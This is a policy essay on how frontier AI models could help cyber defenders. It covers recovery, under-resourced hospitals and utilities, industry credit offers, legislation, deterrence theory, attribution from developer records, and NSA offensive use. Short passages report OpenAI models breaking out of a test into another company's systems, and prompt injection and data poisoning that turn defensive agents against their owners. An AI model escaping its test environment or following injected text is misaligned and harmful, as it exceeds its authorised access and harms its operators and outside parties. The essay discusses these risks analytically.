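NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a guide that many organisations use to plan their defences, has six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The last three deal with an attack that is under way or over. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how AI could help with all six. The table covers the stages after a break-in, using isolation to represent the most urgent part of the response. It also includes replacing old equipment.

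| Stage | What a frontier model can do | What else the organisation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Sort alerts, notice unusual activity, recognise malicious software | Activity logs from every important machine, and someone on duty to act |
| Isolation | Recommend which machines to disconnect, or disconnect them itself | A network divided into sections, authority to shut systems down, a way to work without them |
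| Recovery | Reconstruct what the attacker did, write repair scripts, check restored systems | Offline backups, spare machines, staff who have practised |
| Replacement | List old devices and rank them by risk | Money, new equipment, engineers on site |

A 2021 attack on Ireland's public health service shows how much the later stages depend on the right-hand column. According to PwC's review for the service, an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet on 18 March. Two weeks later, antivirus software detected hacking tools on that computer, but it was set only to monitor them, and nobody acted on the alert in time. On 14 May the attackers encrypted systems across the country, and the service switched off all its computers. Six days later the attackers gave the service the decryption key for free. Even with the key, staff needed until 21 September to restore every server.

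A frontier model might have made a large difference in the first eight weeks by picking out the alert and explaining what the tools were for. It would have helped less over the next four months, when staff had to clean and restart thousands of machines in the right order while hospitals worked with pen and paper.

People who promote AI for defence also see most of its value as coming before recovery. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AISI and the NCSC name three uses: strengthening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, adds in *AI for Cyber Defense* that models can summarise incidents quickly. CSIS's main example for recovery is training staff with realistic scenarios. CSIS also acknowledges that the strongest results for AI-enabled defence still come from controlled or pilot settings.

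Isolating machines is the stage of the response where speed matters most and mistakes do the most harm. Futurescot reports that the NCSC wants "blue" AI agents eventually to detect and contain breaches and fix problems automatically. A hospital's agent might check 1,000 suspicious events a week, of which one is a real break-in, and misjudge 1 per cent of them. It would almost certainly catch the break-in, but it would also disconnect about ten uncompromised machines. Disconnecting a receptionist's laptop might lose the hospital an hour's work, but disconnecting the server that delivers test results to intensive care would disrupt treatment just as an attack could. A hospital could reasonably let the agent isolate laptops automatically and require a person's approval for any system used in patient care.

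### What the NCSC's test found

In March 2026 the NCSC reported how well publicly available models could attack a simulated company network. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, the best models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack in eighteen months. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model at the start of that period, and a full attempt cost about £65. No public model finished the attack. The models were especially bad at reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and at managing several processes at once.

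At £65 an attempt, a criminal could target 1,000 small organisations for £65,000, and a few ransom payments would cover the cost. But the NCSC also found that the models' activity tended to be fairly easy to detect. This favours resilience, because defenders have many chances to notice an intruder who needs dozens of steps.

Signs of an attack help only if someone is monitoring for them. Keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes 4.2 full-time employees working 40-hour weeks, or at least five once holidays are included. A water company with one computer technician has nobody watching on most nights. Automatic monitoring can raise the alarm, but someone with permission to disconnect a pump controller still has to answer the call.

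The finding about unfinished attacks went out of date within weeks, when Mythos Preview took over AISI's practice company network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on AISI's hardest network was 15.4 hours. An attack of that length starting at 6pm on a Friday would be over by 9:30 on Saturday morning, nearly two days before most offices open. No defenders were watching in either test, so the results don't show whether models have become harder to notice. An attacker could also instruct a model to work slowly and quietly, which would give defenders more time to respond but fewer signs of the attack.

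### Hospitals, banks and water companies

Small organisations are the hardest case because they lack things that an AI model can't supply. CSIS expects a lack of "money, urgency, and technical expertise" to leave them behind. *State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat* (Jones, 2026) reports that state technology and security chiefs need more funding, staff and training to protect water, energy and healthcare. *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery* (Quinlan, 2026) reported in November that experts have told state and local governments to start treating outages as a "new normal".

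A community bank mainly needs to protect its record of customers' accounts. If it keeps a clean copy of every account, as American banks can do through an industry scheme called Sheltered Harbor, another institution can help it give customers access to their money after an attack. Many small banks also rent their main systems from a few large suppliers. One well-defended supplier therefore protects hundreds of banks, but a failure there would affect all its clients at once.

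A rural hospital may be an hour's drive from the next emergency department, so it needs paper procedures and working backups to keep treating patients during an attack. It also needs replacements for scanners and monitors that run software nobody updates any more. A water company can often keep supplying its customers by running pumps and valves by hand, if it still employs people who know how. For these organisations, keeping a spare controller may prevent more harm than subscribing to the best AI model.

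Trump's June order gave CISA the job of getting defensive tools to such organisations, but the most visible government help since then has come from two regional pilots by the Office of the National Cyber Director. The first connected security companies with water utilities in Texas. The second, Project Lifeline 250, began in South Carolina in late October and does the same for rural hospitals. Companies including Microsoft, Cisco and Zscaler provide free services for six months.

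The South Carolina pilot goes further into recovery than most schemes. National cyber director Sean Cairncross said that it would supply physical backup devices after an incident so that a hospital could keep providing critical care, and would identify and replace high-risk and outdated equipment. If the companies and officials deliver this, hospitals will get help with the stages where a model is least useful. But the office has not said what happens when the six months end. Hospitals would still have the replacement equipment, but the free monitoring may be gone by May. Starks also notes that the office has so far announced partnerships only with Republican-led states.

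Private funding is also growing, but it is small for the task. After intruders breached more than 100 American water utilities, the consultancy Accenture, the industrial security firm Dragos and the training organisation SANS Institute put $10 million into a foundation for small utilities. Greig (2026) reports in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* that up to 500 utilities will get software, hardware, installation and training. If all 500 places are filled, that is $20,000 each, much less than one technician's annual salary. The scheme is open to utilities with revenue under $100 million, which the three organisations say is 97 per cent of utilities. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, so even if every place went to a water system, the scheme would reach only about 1 per cent of them.

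DEF CON Franklin, a charitable project that grew out of a hacker conference, is raising grants to pay security companies to protect rural water systems. Its founder said that the federal government ultimately has to step in (Geller, 2026, *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*).

In 2021 Congress created the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, with $1 billion over four years. StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026) reports that technology leaders from Florida, New York and Tennessee want Congress to renew the program because it helps smaller governments defend themselves against faster, AI-powered attacks. A town can spend a grant on whatever it lacks, including equipment and people.

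### The value of a billion dollars in credits

On 3 September, OpenAI also promised $1 billion, which it aims to have defenders use within six months. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), the money takes the form of subsidised access to Daybreak, its range of cyber defence models and products, along with training and technical support. Water and wastewater companies, electricity grid operators, local governments and community banks have priority, starting in the United States.

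The offer is valuable to a utility that has never had a specialist look at its systems. OpenAI had earlier given states and utilities affected by attacks on water systems up to $1 million in credits, access and assistance. OpenAI says their teams used the help to check code and settings, write patches and confirm that the fixes worked while the water kept running. A model is of little use to people who don't know how to use it, so OpenAI is also running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which supports thousands of public bodies, to train an initial group of public-sector and water system defenders. CISA ended its funding of the centre in September 2025, and the centre then began charging its members.

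A billion dollars in credits is worth less to utilities than a billion dollars in grants, because they can't use credits to hire a night shift or buy a controller. The cost to OpenAI may also be well below the headline figure, since it sets the price of its own products. When the credits run out, around March 2027 if OpenAI meets its target, a utility that relies on Daybreak will have to start paying, find a substitute or stop using it. Companies often give away a product in the hope of gaining a customer, so a small utility should ask for the later price before it begins.

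The August open letter, which OpenAI published a week before the offer, raises a similar difficulty. Otto reports that the signatories want every organisation to treat security as an immediate priority for its leaders, fix its most dangerous weaknesses and demand higher standards from the technology it buys. They call on security companies to make AI-powered defence accessible to critical infrastructure operators, and on governments to fund protection for essential services that lack staff or budget. They say AI developers should contribute access, money, training and support, and make the actions of autonomous AI systems traceable.

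This is sensible advice, and a hospital could follow most of it with any supplier's products. But many of the signatories sell such products. The list OpenAI published includes several banks and the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, but no hospital, water company or electricity supplier. Five of the seven companies Starks names in the South Carolina pilot signed the letter. If governments provide the funding the letter calls for, much of it will go to businesses like those that signed.

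The British government's advice to companies is cheaper to follow. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* reports that businesses should take the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against ordinary ones. These are to involve the board, get certified under the basic Cyber Essentials scheme and use the NCSC's free guidance and Early Warning service. None of these steps requires a frontier model, and the advice is consistent with Woodward and Rogoyski's observation that AI-run attacks have so far relied on familiar weaknesses.

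### What governments could require

On 21 October, OpenAI followed its offer with proposals for legislation. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that governments should require four groups to secure the systems they control: developers of frontier models, services that host the models, organisations that offer them to the public, and users. OpenAI also wants governments to get advanced AI to defenders and deal with old problems, including "underfunded maintenance and recovery".

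OpenAI's proposals are more than a sales pitch, because it would have to obey some of these rules itself and it drew partly on an embarrassing case in which its own models broke out of a test and into another company's systems. Still, a legal duty on users would create demand for products like Daybreak. Such a duty would make a small clinic more resilient only if it came with funding. Otherwise, the clinic might spend the money it has on proving that it complies.

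Nine days earlier, British ministers had announced measures of their own. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that officials in two pilots used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential flaws in government systems, and that the government will now extend the work. That total measures prevention and doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how quickly a department would recover from an attack that used a different one.

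The rest of the British package has more to do with resilience but is less advanced. Ministers will consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities, so that organisations identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. For example, a hospital might report that a technician stopped an AI agent from shutting down the wrong system, and others using the same agent could then change their settings before it happens to them. Ministers have still to settle the details with Parliament, technical experts and the operators who would have to report. The NCSC and AISI are also working out how to respond to an incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster and further than the emergencies that governments usually plan for.

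CSIS has the most detailed plan for the United States. It wants Congress to pay for repairs at utilities, small businesses and open-source projects, and officials to send technical experts where old industrial systems need individual solutions. It also proposes a national record of breaches, designed by CISA and run by a new federally funded research centre, which would remove identifying details and could publish trends every quarter. A small water company could then learn which attacks were shutting down others like it. CSIS adds that small businesses that have moved their data to large cloud services may already be safer because they share the defences big corporations get, although the connection to the cloud remains a weak point.

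CSIS also proposes using the government's purchasing power. Officials would set minimum security requirements for software and, six months later, apply them to everything that federal agencies and contractors buy. This could help hospitals that use the same products, at no cost to them. CSIS suggests that the government develop the requirements with members of Project Glasswing. These companies know what is technically possible, but they would also be helping to write the rules for their own sales. Officials would need independent advice to tell whether a requirement protects hospitals or merely excludes smaller competitors.

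CSIS is a research organisation and doesn't sell a security product, but its plan depends heavily on building AI deep into the nation's defences. A commentary in CyberScoop is more sceptical about leaving the task to AI developers. It argues that developers want to protect their reputations and the software they depend on, but that their incentive is to limit their own liability, and that they can help with only one part of a very large problem.

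### When the defence itself fails

An AI model that defends a water company can itself fail. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) compare the spread of AI through critical infrastructure with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and created a security problem they still struggle with. They also worry that as AI replaces staff, fewer people will be able to step in when something goes wrong. If that happens, a utility could become less able to survive attacks even as it gets better at detecting them.

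Attackers have already found ways to exploit AI defences. CSIS describes how carefully worded text can make a defensive system reveal private information or even act against its owner, and how false data can train it to give wrong answers. An attacker who controls an agent with authority to disconnect machines could shut down a hospital without writing any malicious software.

The model can also become unavailable without an attack on its user. In June 2026, when the American government barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones and switched the models off for everyone. Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI depends on the same infrastructure it helps to run, because data centres need electricity, water and telecommunications. An attack that cuts power to a region could disable the water company's pumps and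 its connection to the model at the same time. Before relying on a model, the water company should practise detecting an intruder, isolating its controllers and running the pumps by hand with the model switched off.

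## Deterrence by denial

A water company that can run its pumps by hand suffers less when an attack succeeds. It may also face fewer attacks if criminals conclude that it has little reason to pay a ransom. The fourth premise of the argument for cooperation includes the possibility that strong defences discourage attackers from trying.

*Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (Nye, 2016–17) defines deterrence as dissuading people from doing something by making them believe that they will lose more than they gain. Scholars usually trace the distinction between deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial to *Deterrence and Defense* (Snyder, 1961). Deterrence by denial works by convincing potential attackers that an attack will fail or gain them too little.

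Snyder also distinguished deterrence from defence. He wrote that deterrence works on an enemy's intentions, while defence reduces the enemy's capability to do damage (quoted in Yamashita, *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*). For example, a strong lock defends a house against any burglar who tries the door, but it deters only burglars who expect a strong lock.

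Deterrence by denial is more credible than deterrence by punishment, because a country under attack will almost certainly defend itself but may hesitate to retaliate. Denial also works without attribution, since a hospital can restore its systems from backups even if nobody has identified the gang that attacked it.

### Deterred, blocked or displaced

Suppose a hospital and a clinic each face 100 attempted break-ins a year, and four succeed at each, making eight in total. The hospital then improves its defences so that only one attempt in 100 would succeed there. The new total depends on how the attackers respond.

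| Attackers' response | Attempts on the hospital | Break-ins at the hospital | Break-ins at the clinic | Total break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They keep trying and are mostly blocked | 100 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| They are deterred and give up | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| They move to the clinic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

If attackers deterred from a hospital move to a weaker target, such as a clinic, the total number of attacks does not fall. Criminologists call this displacement. The hospital cannot tell from its own records whether the attackers gave up or moved to the clinic. In this example, most of the benefit comes from blocking attacks. The hospital and the clinic together are better off if the attackers waste their time on the hospital than if they leave it alone and attack the clinic.

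### When an attack pays

An attack is worth trying if

*p* × *G* > *C* + *E*

- *p* is the chance of success, as the attacker estimates it.
- *G* is the gain from success, measured by its value to the attacker.
- *C* is the cost of trying, including any tool or access that the attempt uses up.
- *E* is the expected punishment, meaning the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty.

Defenders can reduce *p* by repairing flaws. They can reduce *G* by keeping backups, which give victims less reason to pay a ransom. They can also raise *C* by wasting the attacker's time. Governments raise *E* by prosecuting attackers and retaliating against them.

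For a criminal gang in a country that will not prosecute it, *E* is zero. The NCSC's test put the cost of an automated attempt at about £65. If success is worth £500,000, an attempt pays if its chance of success is above 65 ÷ 500,000, or about 0.013 per cent, which is one success in roughly 7,700 attempts. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) gives the same condition from the defender's side, with attacks no longer paying once the chance of blocking them exceeds 1 − *C*/*G*, which here is 99.987 per cent.

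If the gang succeeds once in 100 attempts, it earns an average of £5,000 per attempt. A defence that halves the gang's chance of success also halves the harm, but the gang still earns £2,500 for every £65 it spends. To deter the gang, defenders would have to make success about 77 times less likely.

The £65 paid only for a model's attempt on a practice network. A real gang must also find victims, rent servers and check the model's work. If these tasks add £2,000 to every attempt, the gang needs a 0.4 per cent chance of success. Negotiating a ransom and laundering the money are expensive too, but the gang pays for them only when it succeeds, so these costs do little to discourage speculative attempts.

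CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports CrowdStrike's assessment that moderately resourced groups are likely to benefit most from AI. They know enough to correct a model's mistakes but used to lack the staff to work at scale. A defence that made an attack unprofitable for these groups three years ago may no longer do so.

Defenders are more likely to deter a gang if they change several parts of the inequality together. Decoys, such as fake servers, can raise the cost of an attempt because the attacker pays for its model to explore them. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) proposes judging a decoy by how much of the attacker's resources it uses up for each unit the defender spends. Suppose decoys raise the cost of an attempt tenfold, to £650. The gang then needs a 0.13 per cent chance of success, so if its chance is 1 per cent, it carries on. If backups instead cut its average gain to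 £50,000, the required chance is the same and it still carries on. With both measures, it needs a 1.3 per cent chance and should give up.

Making repeated access expensive can also deter attackers, but mainly those who expect small gains. *Security Without Detection* (2025) estimates the attacker's total cost at about $147 and the defender's at about half a cent. The researchers expect this to deter attackers who value a target at less than $10,000, but they exclude attackers who need only one exploit to get in and states for which another attempt costs almost nothing.

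### The race to find a flaw

Attackers also have to decide whether to look for new flaws at all. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a defender first chooses how much to invest, and an attacker then decides how hard to search for the same flaw. The attacker does not search if

defender's discovery rate × defender's repair rate ≥ value to attacker × attacker's search productivity ÷ attacker's search cost

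If AI doubles both the speed at which defenders find flaws and the speed at which they fix them, defenders gain a fourfold advantage. But if AI also doubles the attacker's productivity and halves the cost of searching, the attacker's fourfold gain cancels it, and the attacker has as much reason to search as before. Faster repair is therefore especially valuable, because attackers have no repairs to speed up and a better model does not automatically give them an equivalent advantage.

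In the same model, an attacker may at first search harder as defenders improve, to avoid losing the race, but the chance of a successful attack does not rise. An increase in attempts may therefore be a response to better defence.

### When a state has more to lose

A state preparing sabotage may risk much more than £65. Suppose it values shutting down a power company at £5 million. It plans to use a rare exploit that would cost £2 million to replace, and the attempt has an even chance of exposing the exploit. Staff and preparation cost another £200,000. The expected cost of trying is then £1.2 million (half of £2 million, plus £200,000), so if the state does not fear punishment, it needs a 24 per cent chance of success. If defenders cut its chance from 40 to 20 per cent, it should hold back, whereas halving the criminal gang's chance made no difference to the gang's decision.

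Defenders can impose this loss without knowing who the attacker is. Nye points out that a victim who publishes an attacker's code so that others can patch against it may destroy the value of an expensive zero-day. A foothold (hidden access to a network) can be even harder to replace than an exploit if it took months of careful work to establish, and better monitoring makes every use of it riskier.

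However, AI can also make a state more willing to use the exploits it has. The state loses less by exposing an exploit if a model can build a replacement cheaply, or if defenders are likely to find and fix the flaw soon anyway. If either change reduces the exploit's value from £2 million to £200,000, the cost of trying falls to £300,000 and the state needs only a 6 per cent chance of success, so its 20 per cent chance is now enough. Faster discovery by defenders can therefore discourage an attack by making success less likely, or bring it forward by giving the state less reason to save its exploit.

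Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) observe in *The End of the Gray Zone?* that sabotage in wartime has an extra difficulty, because commanders need predictable results at the right moment, and more than once. A patch installed the night before an attack can ruin the plan. Spies, by contrast, can usually wait and may need to succeed only once.

Denial is less likely to stop spies from trying, because an intelligence agency pays its hackers whether or not they attack a particular ministry, and a failed attempt with a stolen password costs it almost nothing. Nye expects at least some attacks by major powers' military or intelligence agencies to get through most defences. But an espionage operation continues long after the attackers get in. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) expects that even with AI, attackers will still find it hard to remain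 inside a determined defender's network and steal precise information. Good defence may therefore reduce what spies steal even if it doesn't reduce the number of attempts.

### Whether the attacker has to know

Since *p* is the attacker's own estimate, a secret improvement in defence can block an attack but cannot deter one until the attacker learns of the improvement. Nye suggests that Japan might have judged the losses and gains from attacking Pearl Harbor more accurately if it had better understood America's ability to recover.

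Criminals who make many cheap attempts can learn from their own failures that defences have improved. For example, a gang that used to succeed once in 100 attempts might now fail 500 times in a row, at a cost of £32,500. If nothing had changed, the chance of such a run would be less than 1 per cent, so the gang would have good reason to think that defences had improved, and a press release would add little. A state planning a single act of sabotage cannot learn this way, so what it already believes about the defences matters more.

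Defenders of computer systems have to be careful about what they reveal when they try to deter attackers. Bahrami and colleagues describe a "signaling paradox" in offensive operations, where a country that reveals a cyber weapon to frighten an enemy also helps the enemy protect itself. Defenders face a milder version of this problem. A hospital that announces how it detects unusual logins teaches intruders how to avoid detection. The hospital could more safely publish the result of an independent test without describing its detection methods. Vague publicity may even make decoys more effective, because attackers who know that some servers are fake, but not which ones, have to be careful with all of them.

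Publicity about cooperation in 2026 could have mixed effects. When Anthropic named its Glasswing partners, attackers learned which companies' products would probably become harder to attack and could guess which would not. In October, OpenAI repeated its warning that defenders have a limited window to act. The warning may persuade a utility to act sooner, but it also gives an attacker with a working exploit a reason to use it quickly. Attackers probably already knew that defences were improving, so the announcements may have changed little.

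### Where displaced attackers go

Displacement is mainly a danger when attackers lack the capacity to attack every target they want. If an attempt costs only £65 and needs no human help, a gang can try both a hospital and a clinic for £130, and it will attack the clinic whether or not the hospital improves its defences. But if the gang relies on one skilled operator who can handle only a few break-ins a month, losing the hospital as a target frees that person to work on the clinic. The attackers who are easiest to deter may therefore also be the most likely to move to other targets.

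The need for skilled people still limits many attacks. CSIS cites the breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, in which one capable person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to work much faster but still directed every stage. An attacker who has to direct every stage must choose between targets.

Healey expects AI defence to mainly benefit a small group of rich, well-organised defenders and the customers of the largest platforms. Industrial control systems, medical devices, old hospital equipment and home routers mostly fall outside that protection, so they are likely to be weaker targets. If attackers switch from a bank to a water company and shut it down, the harm could increase even if the number of break-ins stays the same.

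Attackers driven away from one target will not always find another that is profitable. If a clinic can pay only £30,000 and a gang has a 5 per cent chance of success, each attempt earns £1,500 on average, so a gang that spends £2,000 per attempt will leave the clinic alone. But the ransom a clinic can pay is a poor guide to the harm its patients would suffer, and automation makes even small ransoms worth pursuing by lowering the cost of each attempt.

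Cooperation also causes less displacement when it improves products that both strong and weak organisations use. Nye compares good security habits to public health, in which widespread immunisation makes common infections less of a threat. If Microsoft fixes a flaw and everyone installs the patch, attackers cannot exploit that flaw against another organisation instead, whereas private monitoring for one bank protects only that bank. Small organisations often install patches late, so some displacement remains likely even when the fix is free.

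### Persistent engagement

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argued in *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017) that deterrence is the wrong model for most conflict in cyberspace. As Harknett explained in C4ISRNET's *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm* (2017), people measure the success of deterrence by the absence of action, but action in cyberspace never stops.

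Fischerkeller and Harknett developed the argument into a theory of cyber persistence with Emily Goldman, a strategist at US Cyber Command. In *Letter to the Editor*, Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett (2023) argue that connected states are in constant contact and always looking for weaknesses to exploit. A state can make important gains through many operations, none serious enough to count as an armed attack. North Korea, for example, has used cyber campaigns against financial systems to pay for its missile and nuclear programmes. On this view, a threat to respond later, or to wear the attacker down, does little against a campaign already under way.

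Their alternative is persistent engagement, which the American military adopted in 2018. Its forces operate continuously to learn how adversaries work, disrupt them, and share their findings with governments and companies, which can then protect their systems in advance. American teams have worked with Montenegro and Ukraine to study attackers' methods. In March 2022 the FBI dismantled Cyclops Blink, a Russian network of hijacked devices, before anyone had used it against American interests.

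Fischerkeller and colleagues accept that deterrence may work against cyberattacks as destructive as an armed attack. They also acknowledge that persistent campaigns might discourage adversaries over time, though they do not call this a deterrence strategy. Fischerkeller and Harknett write in *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for U.S. Cyber Strategy* that better protection of networks is essential but not sufficient.

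Critics of persistent engagement doubt that deterrence has failed as thoroughly as the theory requires. Klimburg objects that its supporters have not explained why deterrence failed, or whether it failed completely or only partly. In *Deterrence in cyberspace*, published in The Strategist, Nye sees persistent engagement as a way to reinforce deterrence by raising adversaries' costs. He had earlier compared much cyber activity to crime, which governments try to reduce without expecting to eliminate it. Defences can still influence which targets attackers choose, as they do with burglary.

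This is a good defence of denial, because attackers can be constantly active and still avoid particular targets. Fischerkeller and colleagues still have a strong case about intelligence agencies, whose hackers will be active every day. Making one network harder to enter may change where those hackers work without reducing how much they work. Cooperation between governments and AI developers is useful under either theory, since defenders need to know attackers' methods and close the weaknesses they use. The larger disagreement is over how far a government should go in disrupting attackers on the attackers' own networks.

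### Evidence that denial changes attackers' behaviour

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is one of the more suggestive cases. According to Bahrami and colleagues, Russia opened with cyberattacks to cripple Ukraine's communications and energy systems, but the attacks were limited in scale and Ukraine recovered quickly. Later attacks mostly achieved little, and Russia's hackers fell back on collecting intelligence to support missile and drone strikes. Denial may have contributed to this shift by making sabotage less rewarding, but there are other explanations. Bahrami and colleagues attribute the weak results mainly to the limits of human operators, and Russia could destroy a power station with a missile instead of a cyberattack. Russia also kept launching cyberattacks, so at most their purpose changed.

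Healey describes a longer shift in attackers' methods. Between 1999 and 2004, fast-spreading programs called worms caused losses of more than $250 billion in 2025 dollars, often by exploiting flaws in Microsoft's products. Microsoft then took 8,500 employees off new features for two months to learn to write safer software. Widespread vulnerability declined, and attackers began to rely more on deception. Healey also attributes this shift to the growth of the security industry and the arrival of professional criminals and spies. Cryptocurrency later made break-ins more profitable. In the inequality, *p* fell for one kind of attack while *G* rose for others, which gave criminals new reasons to continue.

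Recent figures do not show that attackers are generally retreating. CSIS cites CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by adversaries using AI rose by 89 per cent from 2024 to 2025, although part of the increase must come from existing attackers adopting AI. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) describes a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services in February 2026 to take over devices with weak passwords and no second login check. The case is consistent with attackers choosing easy targets, but it does not show that other owners' stronger protection deterred this attacker.

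Mosk's count of exploited flaws at the Glasswing firms stayed about level, but this also does not show whether attackers were deterred. He did not count attempts, so he cannot distinguish attackers who gave up from attackers who failed. None of the evidence described here shows that cooperation between a government and an AI developer has deterred an attack.

Scholars disagree about whether better data would show that successful defence deters attackers. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) reports the standard theory that a technology which helps defenders more than attackers reduces the incentive to attack. He also reviews 48 propositions about cyber conflict that other scholars collected, including one that successful defence does not discourage attackers. In *Cyber Deterrence Revisited*, Soesanto blames the slow progress of most thinking on the subject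 on a lack of access to operational data. Intelligence agencies may know of operations that an adversary cancelled because a target had become too difficult, but they have good reasons to keep this secret.

Some analysts want to rely less on denial. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* proposes adding greater accountability, with states acting together to impose consequences on attackers who break international law or agreed norms. The prospect of arrest may deter a gang that can try again for £65 more than another failed attempt would.

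## Deterrence by punishment and offensive use of the same models

Deterrence by punishment relies on making the expected penalty for an attack greater than the expected gain. For example, a gang that makes £3,000 on an average attempt, and would give £2 million to stay out of prison, should stop once the chance of arrest exceeds 0.15 per cent per attempt, or about one in 670. Many gangs don't face even this small risk, because they live in countries that will not extradite them.

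The threat of punishment can deter attackers only if the victim's government can establish who carried out the attack (attribution), the attackers believe it will respond, and they have something to lose, such as their freedom, their money or their access to foreign banks. In early September 2026, The Record reported that a Russian suspected of involvement in bank account takeovers had been extradited to the United States, and that the US was offering $10 million for information about an Iranian accused of attacking critical infrastructure. The reward may make the Iranian afraid to travel, but it will not put him in prison while his own government protects him.

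The economist Thomas Schelling added a fourth condition in the 1960s, that the other side must expect better treatment if it holds back. A government that will be hacked whatever it does has less reason to restrain its own hackers.

The best-known case in which threats may have deterred a state involves China's theft of trade secrets. In 2014 American prosecutors indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial espionage, and in 2015 American officials prepared sanctions. That September, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its companies. The security firm FireEye found in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply. But the fall began in mid-2014, before the agreement, and Xi was reorganising China's military at the time, so the threat of punishment was at most one cause.

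### What a developer's records can prove

In 2016 Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, wrote that attribution can mean identifying the machine that launched an attack, the person at the keyboard, or the party ultimately responsible. A victim's records usually identify only the machine, which the attacker may have rented or hijacked. A developer whose model carried out the attack may have an email address, a payment record, the operator's working hours and every prompt the operator typed. The prompts are especially useful because they can reveal the aim of the attack and the other targets, as they did in the GTG-1002 campaign.

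Suppose intelligence officers think there is a 60 per cent chance that a particular foreign unit carried out an attack. They then learn from a developer that the working hours and list of targets of the attacker's account fit that unit. If such a match is four times as likely when the unit is responsible as when it is not, the odds rise from 3:2 to 6:1, or about 86 per cent. That may be enough for sanctions, though not for a criminal conviction.

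A company's records can also be easier to use in public than secret intelligence. An agency that intercepted a hacker's messages may refuse to reveal them, because the hacker's colleagues would then change how they communicate. Prosecutors can show a court an account record without exposing a spy.

An operator can open an account with a stolen identity, connect through a hijacked computer and type in a language chosen to mislead investigators. Account records identify an operator who does this only if he or she makes a mistake. Other governments also have to take the developer's word for what it found, and a company may have commercial reasons to blame a foreign state.

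Attackers who run an open-weight model themselves leave no such records. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* notes that a researcher has already used one of these models, Kimi K3, to find new flaws. If attackers rent computers to run the model, the rental company will have billing records but may not see what they typed. Investigators otherwise depend on older methods, such as comparing malicious code with earlier samples. These methods may become less reliable if many groups use the same model and their code starts to look alike.

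Governments still publicly name attackers. The NSA (2026) says it joined the FBI on 8 October 2026 in publishing advice about Chinese government-linked hackers who combined automated and hands-on tools to steal data. The advice was meant to help organisations defend themselves, and it would deter the hackers only if being named had consequences for them.

### The case for helping a government attack

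In May 2026 Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, said it "would be insane" not to give the NSA "the most capable hacking tools" (Defense One, 2026). People who agree with him argue that offensive hacking protects citizens in several ways. An agency inside a foreign unit's network may learn which power company the unit plans to attack, and warn the company. The military can disable an attacker's servers before the attack. A government's threats to retaliate are also more believable if it can carry them out.

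Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's senior civilian official for cyber policy, says that cyber operations give leaders options "below the level of armed conflict". *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) reports her saying in September that demand for such operations "far exceeds the supply". Disabling a power station's computers instead of bombing it could spare lives. But leaders may also approve cyberattacks where they would never have used a bomb, which would increase the number of attacks.

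The benefits of offensive cyber operations are hard to check from outside. The power went out in parts of Venezuela during the American operation to seize its president, Nicolás Maduro, and President Trump was among those who attributed the outages to a cyberattack. Experts told CyberScoop that the visible physical attacks could have caused them without any hacking.

Some of the protective work also needs no break-ins, so a developer could help with it without helping anyone attack. Section 702, for example, is a law that lets agencies collect foreigners' messages with the help of American companies. General Joshua Rudd, who directs the NSA and commands Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, told the Senate that this surveillance is one of the command's primary sources of intelligence on threats such as ransomware (*Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, 2026). American teams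 also made more than two dozen "hunt forward" visits in 2025 to search partner countries' networks for intruders, at the partners' invitation. The malicious code found on these missions is often published.

Others argue that rivals will attack with AI whatever the United States does. This seems right, and it is a good reason to prepare defences but a weaker reason to attack, because an American break-in at a Chinese ministry doesn't fix the flaw that Chinese hackers are using against an American hospital.

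### Mythos at the NSA

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers placed inside the agency. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026), the engineers were helping the agency use the model and adapt it for specialised applications. The Financial Times's unnamed sources expected the model to be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran. They did not know whether the engineers were assisting in live operations.

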